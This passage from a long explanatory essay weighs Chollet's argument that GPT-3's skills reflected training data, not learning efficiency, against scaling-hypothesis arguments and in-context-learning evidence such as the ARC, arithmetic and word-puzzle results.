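# Skill versus skill-acquisition efficiency: the argument that GPT-3 was not a step toward general intelligence

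## GPT-3 and the question it raised

GPT-3 is a language model, a neural network that continues a piece of text. The American company OpenAI presented it in May 2020. Given a few lines of instruction, it could translate a sentence or answer a question, though OpenAI had not trained it separately for either task. Some people concluded that general intelligence in machines was closer than they had thought. Others disagreed, and the most developed argument on their side came from Chollet (2019). In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, he argued that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In his view, skill itself is a poor guide to intelligence because enough training data can produce almost any skill, and a machine that gained its skills this way may be no better than before at acquiring the next one. The dispute over GPT-3 is largely about whether this argument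 applies to it.

### A network that predicts text

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, trained eight neural networks of the same basic design, with 125 million to 175 billion parameters. Parameters, or weights, are the numbers in a network that training adjusts. The largest of the eight is called GPT-3. It had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor, GPT-2, and nearly the same architecture. OpenAI later released variants such as text-davinci-003, which are different models, so their scores are not scores for GPT-3.

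Everything GPT-3 does comes from predicting the next token. A token is a unit of text, usually a word or a fragment of a word. The network takes up to 2,048 tokens and gives every possible next token a probability. During training, a program adjusts the network's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. Training reduces the loss, which is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability that the network gave to the actual next token. A network that predicted every token correctly and with certainty would have a loss of zero.

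Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 this way on 300 billion tokens. About 60% of the text came from a filtered crawl of the public web, and the rest came from another set of web pages, two collections of books and English-language Wikipedia. They drew more often on the sources they thought better, so training repeated Wikipedia more than three times but used less than half of the web crawl. Nobody had to label the text, because the right answer to each prediction is already in it. Researchers call this stage pretraining because it comes before anyone gives the network a particular task.

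### Giving the network a task

Until then the usual way to get good performance on a particular task was fine-tuning, a second round of training on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples of that task. Brown and colleagues pointed out that people need nothing of the kind: a short instruction or a couple of examples will usually do. (Chollet had made much the same complaint about data-hungry systems.) So they left the weights fixed and put the task into the input, which is called the prompt. A prompt for translation might read:

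```
Translate English to French.
house → maison
bread → pain
cheese →
```

If the network gives *fromage* a high probability as the continuation, it has in effect translated the word. This is a few-shot prompt because it includes two worked examples. With one example it would be one-shot, and with only the instruction, zero-shot. In their few-shot tests, Brown and colleagues typically supplied 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the 2,048-token context window.

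Examples can also supply information missing from the task itself. One test in the paper asks for the last word of a passage. The passage alone doesn't show that the answer must be a single word, so a language model spreads its probability over other continuations too. A few completed fill-in-the-blank lines at the top of the prompt remove the ambiguity.

Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, meaning that the network performs a task from instructions or examples in the prompt, with no change to its weights. They intended the term to leave open whether a network that completes the prompt above has worked out from the examples what to do or has recognized a task it met many times in pretraining. Translation cannot settle the question, because the web contains plenty of English and French side by side. Only a task that does not closely resemble anything in the training text could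 settle it, and it is hard to be sure of having found one when that text is a large part of the web.

### The scaling hypothesis

The scaling hypothesis is the view that larger networks, trained on more data with more computation, will reach general intelligence without a fundamentally new idea. The best-known statement of it in connection with GPT-3 is Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay from May 2020, since revised. Someone can hold this view and still have a low opinion of GPT-3. Gwern calls GPT-3 an "idiot savant of text" and thinks text prediction is a big part of general intelligence, but not all of it.

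GPT-3 seemed to support the hypothesis in two ways. First, the loss of the networks that Brown and colleagues trained followed a power law in the amount of computation, so each tenfold increase in computation multiplied the loss by roughly the same factor, somewhat below one. Earlier work had found this pattern in smaller networks, and it now held, with small deviations, over a further hundredfold increase in computation. The curve did not bend, although Gwern had suspected from other recent models that it was starting to, and that by about 100 billion parameters it might be hard to justify going further. GPT-3 also cost little by the standards of governments and large companies, so there was money to train larger models.

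The other was in-context learning. OpenAI had added no component for learning new tasks from examples. Gwern's explanation is that a small network can lower its loss by memorizing, but the variety of a web-sized corpus eventually makes memorizing less efficient than learning the general procedure. In this account, the change happens first for particular skills, such as addition, and then for picking up a task from its context. If so, abilities that researchers had expected to need special designs would appear as networks got larger. This was a conjecture about what happens inside the network, and the loss curves do not test it.

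The loss also does not directly measure what anyone means by intelligence. The curve predicts how well a larger network will guess the next token, but not which abilities will come with the better guesses. In the post *larger language models may disappoint you* (November 2021), the blogger nostalgebraist started from the enthusiasts' premise that the loss would keep falling, but expected that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. He still thought people would make wonderful things with them.

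### General intelligence and timelines

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition, and some of the disagreement over GPT-3 comes from this alone. Irpan (2020), in *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, defines AGI as a system that matches or exceeds humans at almost all (95% or more) economically valuable work. He prefers this definition because it concerns the effect on society and leaves open how the system achieves this. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024), in *ARC Prize 2024*, define AGI as a system that can efficiently acquire new skills and solve novel problems for which nobody designed or trained it. A machine that learned nearly every occupation from vast amounts of training data on each could meet Irpan's definition but not Chollet's.

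A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or AI with comparably large effects, will arrive, usually stated as a set of dates with probabilities. In 2015 Irpan, a machine-learning researcher, put a 10% chance on AGI by 2045, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. In August 2020 he moved the 10% date to 2035 and the 50% date to 2045, and kept the 90% date at 2070. He had changed his mind before people began experimenting with GPT-3, but GPT-3 prompted him to write down why.

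Irpan's main reasons concerned data and computation. He had assumed that larger networks would need ever larger sets of labelled data, and the human work of labelling cannot grow tenfold every few years. GPT-3 had learned from raw web text, which made that obstacle look smaller. In 2015 he had also guessed that half of the progress towards AGI would come from computation and half from better algorithms, and he now put computation at 65%. That share affects the dates because worldwide consumer demand pays for faster hardware, whereas new ideas depend on a much smaller community of researchers. He says the particular years come from gut feeling, and part of the change was only a wider spread of dates, because research had surprised him more often than he had allowed for.

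Others moved further. One commenter on *GPT-3 Fiction Samples*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, went from a 50% chance of human-level AGI within 40 years to a 50% chance within 10. Andy Jones, in *Are we in an AI overhang*, also on LessWrong, predicted that within months GPT-3 would set off projects a hundred times larger at Google, Facebook and similar companies. Nine months later he called his post "shrill" and said he had thought his reaction was near the median when it was an outlier. These reactions show how GPT-3 struck some attentive people, but they are poor evidence of what most researchers thought. Gwern complained that researchers had shown remarkably little interest in the paper, and that the public took notice only after OpenAI let some people try the model.

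### The critique came first

François Chollet, already well known for creating the neural-network library Keras, was working at Google when he wrote *On the Measure of Intelligence*, dated 5 November 2019. With the paper he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, a set of 1,000 puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The format closely resembles a few-shot prompt, which gives some worked examples and leaves one to complete. But every puzzle follows a different rule, so practice on old puzzles should help little with a new one. Gwern, who took the opposite side in the argument about scaling, also mentioned ARC as a possible model for testing the flexibility that ordinary language benchmarks missed in GPT-3.

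In February 2020 Chollet opened a competition to solve ARC on Kaggle, a data science contest website. The technology publication TechTalks (2020) reported a $20,000 prize and a final deadline of 27 May. According to ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the ARC competitions, the competition was meant to test Chollet's hypothesis that existing methods could not easily beat the benchmark. Chollet said at the launch that he did not expect anyone to solve it fully within ten years. OpenAI's web page for the GPT-3 paper, *Language models are few-shot learners* (2020), is dated 28 May, one day after the deadline.

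Critics later used Chollet's argument against GPT-3, but he wrote it before the model appeared, so nobody can fairly say that he raised the bar after GPT-3 had cleared it. However, he was criticizing the habit of judging AI by its skill at tasks such as board games and video games. A program that plays one game well cannot pick up another from three examples in its input. The critics still had to show that GPT-3 is like such a program in the relevant respects. They could not use the Kaggle contest to show this, because entries closed before OpenAI published the model.

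Critics cite a separate result. Chollet and colleagues report that the original GPT-3 scored 0% on ARC's public evaluation set of 400 puzzles by direct prompting. In direct prompting, the model receives each puzzle as text and answers without search, fine-tuning or an outside program.

Sceptics argue that GPT-3's skills came from an enormous amount of training data, and therefore gave no reason to think general intelligence was any closer. Chollet and colleagues extend this argument to the whole period from 2020 to early 2024, when they say scaling increased skill at particular tasks while generality stayed roughly constant. Others argue that a network that learns tasks from a handful of examples, without being designed to, has begun to acquire skills. Because this ability came from scale alone, they say, it was a reason to expect general intelligence sooner.

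The two sides part on five points:

1. How to count pretraining. Measured against the examples in the prompt, GPT-3 needed very little to take up a task. Measured against 300 billion tokens, it needed far more text than any person reads.
2. What ARC measures, and whether a low score on it shows a lack of general learning ability or of something narrower.
3. Why language models of the GPT-3 period failed it. They may have been unable to deal with novelty, or the conversion of pictures into strings of text may have hidden what they could do.
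4. What later success on ARC shows. Systems that did better often searched, reasoned at length or retrained on the puzzle in front of them, and each side can claim that as support.
5. What follows for forecasts. Even if GPT-3 had no general intelligence at all, it might still have been a component of a system that would, or have drawn in the money and people to build one.

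## The case that skill bought with data is not intelligence

The sceptics distinguish being good at something from being good at learning new things. In people the two usually go together, so it rarely matters which of them "intelligent" means. Chollet argues that a machine can be skilled without being good at learning, and that researchers have kept building skilled programs in the hope of getting intelligent ones.

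### Skill and the ability to acquire it

In 2007 the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter condensed some 70 definitions of intelligence into one: an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Chollet sees two ideas in this definition. An agent needs skill at particular tasks to achieve goals, and it also needs an ability to learn because it may not know the environments in advance. Psychologists make a similar distinction between crystallized abilities such as reading, which people acquire through experience, and the fluid intelligence they use on unfamiliar problems.

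The founders of AI also had different goals for the field. In 1968 Marvin Minsky defined it as making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if humans did them. A definition that goes back to John McCarthy asks for machines that do tasks they have never seen or been prepared for. A strong chess program meets Minsky's definition but not McCarthy's.

Chollet sides with McCarthy. He defines the intelligence of a system as how efficiently it acquires skills over "a scope of tasks", after allowing for three things: its priors, its experience and the generalization difficulty of the tasks. Priors are the relevant information that the system holds before it starts learning a task, and experience is the relevant new information that it receives while learning. Generalization difficulty is how far the behaviour needed at test time differs from the simplest behaviour that succeeds in training.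 Suppose that two systems start with the same knowledge and end up equally good at a game, one after ten matches and the other after ten thousand. They have the same skill, but the system that needed ten matches is the more intelligent. (Chollet also gives the definition as a formula, which settles some questions that the sentence leaves open.)

Chollet includes the phrase "a scope of tasks" because he does not believe that intelligence can be general without limit. People, for example, are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but bad at finding the longest one. He therefore treats general intelligence as a matter of degree within some range of tasks, usually the range humans can handle. On this view, a step toward general intelligence would be a gain in learning efficiency over that range.

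### Why chess skill means less in a machine

Chess once looked like a good test of intelligence. The psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote in 1973 that playing it involves planning, evaluation and several kinds of learning. Then in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the best player in the world, and researchers realized they had learned very little about human thought. They knew how to build a chess program, but neither the program nor the knowledge was useful for anything except similar board games.

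Chollet thinks Newell was right about people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have learned it in one lifetime, using an ability that could have served for many other skills. Chess skill is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a human. The same inference fails for a program, because someone who already understands chess may have written that understanding into it, in which case the intelligence is the programmer's. Chollet says a program like this is no more intelligent than the ink and paper used to write down a proof. In *François Chollet*, an August 2020 interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast, he also compared such a program to a road, which connects one place to one other, whereas a road-building company can connect any two.

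### Two ways to buy skill

Chollet describes two ways to "buy" skill. One is to write human knowledge into a program, and few people would mistake the result for intelligence. The other is to supply more training data, which makes the mistake easier because the machine does learn. Chollet accepts that a learning machine may be intelligent but denies that learning guarantees it, and his example is one of the simplest learners possible.

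A program could play a video game using a table that pairs situations with actions that work well in them. In a new situation, it would find the most similar one in the table and take the action stored there. (Programmers can build this with a locality-sensitive hash function, which files similar inputs together.) The program learns, since every new entry can change what it does, and it generalizes a little, since it can handle situations close to those in the table. If its developers can generate unlimited play, they can add entries until every situation in the game is near one of them. The program will then play extremely well.

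Adding entries to the table makes the program more skilled, but it doesn't help in situations far from any entry. How well the program generalizes depends on its measure of similarity, which is the same with ten entries as with ten billion. So when training data is unlimited, we can't use a high score on a task to tell an intelligent system from the table. Chollet goes further and says that building a system that scores high in this way brings general AI no closer.

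Outside games, it is hard to get enough entries. If ten values of each variable give adequate coverage, a situation with three variables needs 1,000 entries and one with twenty needs 100 billion billion. Chollet's real-world example is driving, where 30 million training situations were not enough for a neural network to learn by plain supervised training. In the interview he contrasted this with the 20 or 30 hours of practice a person needs, given what they already know.

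The blogger Palermo (2021), writing in *Talk Review*, was at first confused that the argument treats built-in assumptions as a way of cheating, since generalization is impossible without them. Chollet's answer is that a fair test should control for built-in knowledge about the tasks, but not for built-in strategies for turning experience into skill, because those strategies are the intelligence the test is trying to measure.

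The lookup table proves that unlimited data can produce skill without intelligence, but not that any particular skilled system lacks intelligence. The comparison gets weaker when a system handles far more variety than its data could cover. To apply the example to neural networks, Chollet also needs a factual claim about how they work. He says that the evidence in 2019 pointed to deep learning models (neural networks with many layers) being "conceptually similar to a locality-sensitive hashtable". That claim could turn out to be wrong, even though the lookup table is a sound argument about what skill can show.

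### Degrees of generalization

By generalization Chollet means the ability to handle situations or tasks that differ from earlier ones. He distinguishes four degrees of it.

| Degree | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only cases with no uncertainty left in them | A program that plays tic-tac-toe by going through every position |
| Local | New cases of a familiar task, given dense examples | A classifier that tells cats from dogs in new photographs |
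| Broad | Unforeseen situations across a wide category of related tasks, without further human help | A robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee |
| Extreme | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | Humans |

A system may handle a new situation well only because its developers foresaw it and built in the answer. Chollet therefore cares most about developer-aware generalization, which means handling situations that neither the system nor its developers have encountered. In 2019 he placed machine learning at the level of local generalization and thought that even the most advanced systems had arguably not reached broad generalization.

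His main example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. OpenAI trained it on 45,000 years of play, and it beat top human players. The company called it a step towards systems that can handle the complexity and uncertainty of the real world. But once the public could play against it, non-champion players found strategies within days that reliably beat it. It could also play only a restricted version of the game, with 16 characters instead of more than 100.

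The restriction is weak evidence, since OpenAI may have chosen to train on fewer characters. The defeats are better evidence. Human experts also lose to strategies they haven't seen, but a thousandth of Five's practice is 45 years, and it is hard to imagine a person with that much experience losing reliably to amateurs. Five fits Chollet's description of very high skill with only local generalization, though one system is not enough to show that all neural networks are like this.

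### The "AI effect"

Defenders of AI had heard similar objections before. The writer Pamela McCorduck observed that whenever somebody got a computer to do something, such as play good checkers, "a chorus of critics" said that it wasn't thinking. This pattern is called the AI effect. If critics stop counting an ability as intelligent as soon as a machine has it, no machine can satisfy them.

Chollet replies that the original mistake was to treat chess as a test of intelligence for machines. People did so because the only chess players they knew were human, and in humans, skill at chess does indicate intelligence. When a program wins without general intelligence, a critic who points this out hasn't changed the standard. He argues that the researchers who wrote the program showed intelligence, and that people who complain of an "AI effect" confuse the researchers' thinking with the program it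 produced. He concludes that skill at a task doesn't demonstrate intelligence unless the task is itself to acquire skills across a broad range of tasks.

Without that exception, the position would be unfalsifiable. Chollet concedes that methods derived from deep learning may one day generalize more strongly, but he says that beating humans at another game with unlimited data would not show this. Researchers would have to measure how much prior knowledge and data a system needs to acquire a skill, and how difficult the tasks are in the developer-aware sense.

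Chollet's later conduct also suggests that evidence could change his mind, and so that his view was falsifiable. In 2024, when he and Mike Knoop launched a $1 million prize for progress on ARC, he still said of people who expected language models to become general, "They're confusing skill and intelligence" (quoted at the head of Patel's interview, *Francois Chollet, Mike Knoop*). That December, in a statement quoted by Willison (2024), he credited OpenAI's new system o3 with "novel task adaptation ability never seen before in the GPT-family models".

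In practice, the position can become too easy to defend. After any success, a sceptic can say that the developers knew what kind of test was coming, or that something similar must have been in the training data, which is hard to check with a corpus as large as GPT-3's. The reply to the AI effect is therefore fair only when critics choose the test in advance and say how much preparation they will allow. Chollet published a test before GPT-3 existed, but critics who name no test and use his distinction only after each new success cannot fairly make that reply.

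### What Chollet said about GPT-3

Chollet himself applied the argument to GPT-3 in the August 2020 interview, more tentatively than some who later cited him. He said the interesting thing about GPT-3 was the idea that it might learn new tasks from a few examples, which would be new and worth investigating if true. But he was "not entirely convinced" that anyone had shown it. Given how much text GPT-3 had trained on, he thought it was very likely matching the task in the prompt with one from its training data, "just recognizing the task" instead of developing a model of it.

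His other remarks on the Lex Fridman Podcast follow from this. He thought GPT-3 would write a program well if it had seen that program in training, but would not generalize to unfamiliar programming problems. In his view, its apparent reasoning reproduced patterns from its data, so a model trained on the whole web could seem to reason in many situations and still fail in a novel one. He also complained that only plausibility constrained its text, so asking the same question in two ways could produce contradictory answers.

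He expected a larger model to write more plausible text that fitted its context better, but with the same flaws. He also thought that text would run short before computing power did, because OpenAI was already training on close to the entire web. Irpan had drawn nearly the opposite lesson about data from GPT-3.

Chollet still saw value in GPT-3. He thought that a significant part of intelligence, though not all of it, might be a giant associative memory, and that GPT-3 had done more than earlier efforts to make the web's knowledge available to machines. He suggested that people might write explicit reasoning programs that draw on the knowledge in such models, so GPT-3 could be a component of a more intelligent system.

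His public talks over the following year were about deep learning in general. In November 2020, he spoke at *Conceptual Abstraction and Analogy in Natural and Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), about what deep learning can and cannot do. In December, he gave a tutorial with Melanie Mitchell and Christian Szegedy, *Abstraction & Reasoning in AI systems* (2020), at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. Palermo's notes on his part of the tutorial quote him at length and include his reason for expecting neural networks to fail at novelty.

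A neural network, Chollet said there, learns a smooth mapping from inputs to outputs and handles a new input by interpolation, which means estimating an answer from known points nearby. This works for perception, since a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but not for problems with a discrete structure, such as sorting a list or finding prime numbers. You can infer almost nothing about whether a number is prime from the numbers next to it, so a network that relies on interpolation would need training on practically every case. For such problems Chollet recommended program search, which tries combinations of predefined operations until one reproduces the given examples. He expected future systems to combine the two, with neural networks guiding the search.

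If GPT-3 could only interpolate, this would explain why it merely recognized tasks. But the talk presented a theory about smooth functions, and Chollet had not measured how GPT-3 behaved on tasks that were new to it. His view had changed little by September 2021, when the abstract of his Harvard lecture, *Why abstraction is the key to intelligence, and what we're still missing* (Chollet, 2021), described deep learning systems as still "brittle, data-hungry" and limited in how well they generalize.

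Others made the same case. The LessWrong post *The Extrapolation Problem* applies it to GPT-3 by name, arguing that more data only widens the range in which a network can interpolate, and that no amount of data or computation will teach today's networks to go beyond it. Chollet's 2019 paper is more careful, since it leaves open what deep learning might later achieve. Mitchell's review *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) concludes that no AI system of the time was anywhere close to forming humanlike abstractions. Mitchell is well qualified to judge, but she and Chollet had organized the November symposium together, so their views are not wholly independent.

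### Why breadth is not enough

Unlike Deep Blue and OpenAI Five, which could each play only one game, GPT-3 could translate, do arithmetic, unscramble anagrams and answer analogy questions from an American college-entrance test, all from prompts, as Gwern points out. If the problem with earlier systems was that they were narrow, GPT-3 seems to have overcome it.

Before GPT-3 appeared, Chollet had already argued that doing well on many tasks does not necessarily show intelligence. By 2019 researchers were using collections of tasks, such as GLUE and SuperGLUE for language, in place of single ones. He thought these collections were useful but said they still measured skill, because developers knew the tasks in advance and could practise for them, build in knowledge about them, or bring in outside knowledge through pretraining. An intelligence test for people also uses many tasks, but it can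 measure an ability because it assumes that the people taking it have not practised those tasks. If a system has prepared for the tasks, adding more of them only measures more skills.

This objection partly applies to GPT-3. OpenAI had not trained the model separately for each task, which somewhat weakens the complaint about developers practising for a known test. The complaint about pretraining still applies in full, because the web contains pages of solved anagrams whether or not anyone at OpenAI thought of them. A thousand lookup tables, each for a different game, would together do a thousand things and still have no general intelligence. On Chollet's terms, a system could be competent at everything people commonly write about and still generalize only locally. Broad generalization means coping with the unforeseen, which competence at familiar tasks cannot establish, however many there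 are.

In the interview, Chollet extended this argument to a model trained on every piece of data humanity has ever produced. It would be ready for many situations, he argued, but the future would still differ from the past. A model trained on text from 2002 would lack words and common-sense facts that people in 2020 took for granted, and he agreed that GPT-3 had no information about the coronavirus. The example supports his argument less well than he wanted, because missing facts show that a model is out of date, and a person returning from years on a remote island would lack them too. The relevant test for his argument is whether the model can use the new facts once somebody supplies them in the prompt.

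The comparison with a table also has a limit that matters more for GPT-3 than for a game. A vocabulary of only 1,000 words allows 10^30 strings of ten words, while GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion (3 × 10^11) tokens. Most of those strings are nonsense, but even the sensible ones far outnumber what any corpus could hold, so GPT-3 cannot have been answering from stored prompts. It must have treated some prompts as similar even though their words were quite different. Chollet's account of the table allows for this, since he says that how far it generalizes depends on how abstract its measure of similarity is. He was right to call what GPT-3 did recognition if it matched only wording and familiar formats. But if it could match the underlying procedure of a task across unfamiliar material, recognizing a task becomes much harder to distinguish from learning one.

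## The case that GPT-3 had begun to learn new tasks

To answer Chollet, people had to show only that pretraining had given GPT-3 some ability to pick up tasks it had not been trained to do, and that larger networks had more of this ability than smaller ones, not that GPT-3 was intelligent. OpenAI's paper offered evidence for both claims, and Gwern built a general argument on that evidence. Researchers then spent several years investigating whether the ability was really learning.

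### Learning to learn

Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's training and use as meta-learning, or learning to learn, with an outer loop and an inner loop. The outer loop is pretraining, which gives the network a broad set of skills and an ability to recognize patterns. The inner loop runs within a single prompt, where the network uses those abilities to work out what task to perform. Anything it picks up there lasts only for that prompt.

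Predicting web text can train the inner loop because ordinary pages often contain small repeated tasks, such as a column of sums or a glossary. A network that works out the pattern from the first few lines will predict the remaining lines better, so training favours networks that can do this. On this account, the 300 billion tokens produced a learner as well as a stock of skills, and the way to test the learner is to give it a handful of examples. (Whether pretraining counts as the learner's own experience or as something closer to its evolution is a separate question.)

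The main evidence is that larger networks gained more from the examples. Averaged over 42 benchmarks, accuracy without examples rose steadily with network size, and accuracy with examples rose faster. On the test that asks for the last word of a passage, examples in fill-in-the-blank form lowered the smallest network's accuracy by almost 20 percentage points and raised GPT-3's by about 10. On the college-entrance analogies, GPT-3 scored 53.7% without examples and 65.2% with them, while applicants averaged 57%. The smaller networks showed no comparable gain. On some tasks, examples hardly helped at any size. GPT-3 did little better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

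Brown and colleagues warn that the 42-benchmark average is not a rigorous measure. A larger network has probably learned more tasks in pretraining, so the examples in a prompt are more likely to match one it already knows. This could explain why the gain from examples grows with network size, even if no network learns a task from a prompt.

### Tests meant to be unfamiliar

Tasks unlikely to appear in web text are therefore better evidence, and Brown and colleagues devised several. To test arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems of each type and asked GPT-3 for the exact answer. With examples in the prompt, it scored as follows.

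| Problem | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | 25–26% |
| Five-digit addition and subtraction | 9–10% |
| Two-digit multiplication | 29.2% |
| Two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5) | 21.3% |

The next largest network, with 13 billion parameters, solved two-digit addition and subtraction about half the time and got less than 10% on everything else.

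Brown and colleagues checked whether GPT-3 had memorized the answers by searching its training data for the three-digit problems, written either with symbols or with the words "plus" and "minus". They found 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions, far too few to explain the scores. They also noticed that wrong answers often came from a failure to carry a 1, and took this as a sign that GPT-3 was attempting the calculation.

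The search rules out a table of whole sums, but the carrying errors are ambiguous, because a network that had memorized single-digit sums and applied them column by column would make the same mistake. Accuracy also falls more steeply than occasional slips would explain. If each column had the same independent chance of being right, 80% on three-digit addition would imply about 93% per column and about 69% on five-digit sums, but GPT-3 got 9 or 10%. Gwern blames part of GPT-3's trouble with arithmetic on the way it splits text into tokens, which may be right, but GPT-3 was not using the procedure children learn at school.

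The arithmetic scores are also weak evidence of learning from the prompt. GPT-3 with no examples outperformed every smaller network that was given them, so most of its skill was there before the prompt began. But the scores do suggest that pretraining can produce something more general than stored answers.

The word puzzles are better evidence of learning from the prompt. In each puzzle, the model has to recover a word from a distorted version of it. Brown and colleagues used 10,000 common words and up to 100 examples.

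| Task | Example | No examples | One example | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove inserted symbols | s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n → succession | 8% | 45% | 67% |
| Unscramble all but the first two and last two letters | opoepnnt → opponent | 9% | 26% | 40% |
| Rotate the letters back into place | lyinevitab → inevitably | 4% | 22% | 38% |
| Unscramble all but the first and last letters | criroptuon → corruption | 2% | 9% | 15% |
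| Reverse the word | stcejbo → objects | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

GPT-3 could rarely do any of these tasks from an instruction alone, and they are so artificial that few web pages would contain them. Brown and colleagues concluded that the model "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", though they could not be certain about the training data. When they looked for overlaps between the puzzles and that data, they mostly found palindromes and trivial cases such as "kayak = kayak". The scores are more impressive because GPT-3 read text as tokens, which average 0.7 words each, so it usually had to work out the letters within a token.

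But none of the models, whatever their size, could reverse a word. For a person, reversal is the second-easiest rule in the table, after removing the symbols, and a hundred examples make it obvious. Tokenization may be part of the reason, but it makes unscrambling harder too. So if GPT-3 was learning rules from the prompt, it could learn some and not others, and a rule's simplicity did not determine whether GPT-3 could learn it.

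The last of these tests used invented words. Brown and colleagues defined a nonexistent word and asked for a sentence containing it. After one worked example written by a person, GPT-3 produced five sentences in a single sitting, and the researchers discarded none. Told that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it, GPT-3 wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", forming the past tense without being shown it. All five sentences were at least plausible. GPT-3 could evidently use a new word once somebody explained it, which bears on Chollet's complaint that a model trained on old text would lack new words. The demonstration had only five sentences, though, and using a new noun in an ordinary sentence takes little more than knowing how nouns work.

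Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 was learning new tasks. They described a spectrum from recognizing a task that appeared in training in the same form to learning a skill entirely from scratch, and thought GPT-3's position probably varied by task. Tasks involving scrambled or invented words seemed the most likely to be new. They also said it isn't clear which tasks humans learn from scratch.

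### Gwern's argument from scale

Gwern went further and took the results to demonstrate that GPT-3 had learned to learn. He argues that varied data make memorizing inefficient, as arithmetic illustrates. He guesses that a network could store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, but the web contains far more sums than that. In the same way, training on procedures that differ slightly from one page to the next would push a network to find a general method of picking up procedures.

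If this is right, it answers Chollet's lookup-table argument. The table could grow without limit, so it never had to replace its entries with a rule, but a network has a fixed number of parameters and has to compress its training data.

Gwern's evidence came mostly from systems other than GPT-3. Game-playing networks trained on hundreds of levels of a game learned those levels individually and got worse at others, but networks trained on thousands of levels began to handle ones they had not seen. He also quotes Matthew Botvinick of the AI company DeepMind, who said of meta-learning that "it's something that just happens". Botvinick's group had seen it appear in networks that had a memory and were trained by trial and error on a series of related tasks. In those experiments, people had made the tasks vary systematically. Web text varies too, but nobody arranged it for this purpose, so the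 comparison makes Gwern's conclusion plausible but does not establish it.

He also explains why better prediction might require reasoning. A program that guesses characters at random needs 8 bits to specify each one. Knowing how often each letter occurs reduces this to about 5, and by about 2 bits a network has begun to produce sentences that make sense. People reach about 0.7 bits. The remaining errors are rare and subtle. For example, a network that always gets "he" and "she" right, when the name makes the answer clear, gains less than 0.02 bits per character over one that guesses. So logic, causes and people's intentions start to matter in the last small improvements in the loss, and a network that predicted text as well as a person would have to understand them.

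Gwern admits that he had never found this argument convincing, because a network might need more text than exists, or might keep absorbing surface facts without ever learning to reason. GPT-3 persuaded him that the approach worked in practice. But that conclusion assumes that GPT-3's results were learning, so the argument can't also be used to show that they were. He also acknowledged that the argument predicts little. When asked what a network with a 30% lower loss would be able to do, he answered that he did not know.

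He also replied to people who say that a system is "just" doing something simple. He argued that any intelligent machine would consist of well-defined steps with no intelligence in them, so finding such steps cannot be evidence that a machine isn't intelligent. This answers someone who dismisses GPT-3 as a lot of multiplication. Chollet's claim that GPT-3 is "just recognizing the task" is different, because it predicts that GPT-3 will fail when there is no known task to recognize.

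### Recognition as inference

Between 2021 and 2023, several groups tested that prediction. The networks they studied are old now, but they include GPT-3 and its contemporaries, which are the ones in dispute.

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, worked out how a network could do well from examples without learning any new task. A web page usually has a hidden theme, which they call a concept. Short biographies, for instance, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. To predict such a page, a network has to infer the concept from the opening lines. Given the prompt "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was", it can make the same inference and answer "Polish". In symbols:

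```
p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)
```

The network in effect averages the answers that each known concept would give, weighting each concept by how well it fits the prompt. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is multiplied by exp(*n* · *r*), where *r* is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two concepts give to an example. If each example is half as likely under the wrong concept, ten examples reduce its relative weight to about a thousandth. Xie and colleagues proved that the right concept wins in the long run, provided that each example carries enough information to outweigh the confusion caused by stringing unrelated examples together. (Biographies do not normally jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi".)

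This could explain why accuracy rises with the number of examples even if GPT-3 learns no new skill. The same explanation could apply to the word puzzles if pretraining included anything like them.

Xie and colleagues then built a small artificial language to check the theory. They generated 1,000 documents, about 10 million tokens, from five concepts, and trained small networks to predict them. The networks could follow prompts based on those five concepts, and did better with more and longer examples. In-context learning failed when the prompts came from five random concepts that were not in the training data.

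That is what Chollet's view predicts, and here, unlike with web text, the experimenters knew exactly what the training data contained. But five concepts are easy to memorize, so training on them would not push a network to develop a general method, and Gwern's argument also predicts failure here. The theory assumes that the concept in the prompt is one from pretraining, so it cannot show that in-context learning is limited to such concepts. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, proved a related result with limits on the number of examples needed, and concluded that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". They too assumed that the pretraining data were a mixture of tasks.

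One result of the experiment complicates Gwern's argument. A Transformer, the general design GPT-3 uses, reached a loss of 1.33 and an accuracy of 81% on the prompts. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a slightly worse loss of 1.35 but an accuracy of 96%. Two networks can therefore predict text about equally well and differ considerably in how much they learn from examples, so a falling loss does not by itself guarantee a better learner.

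### Replacing the labels at random

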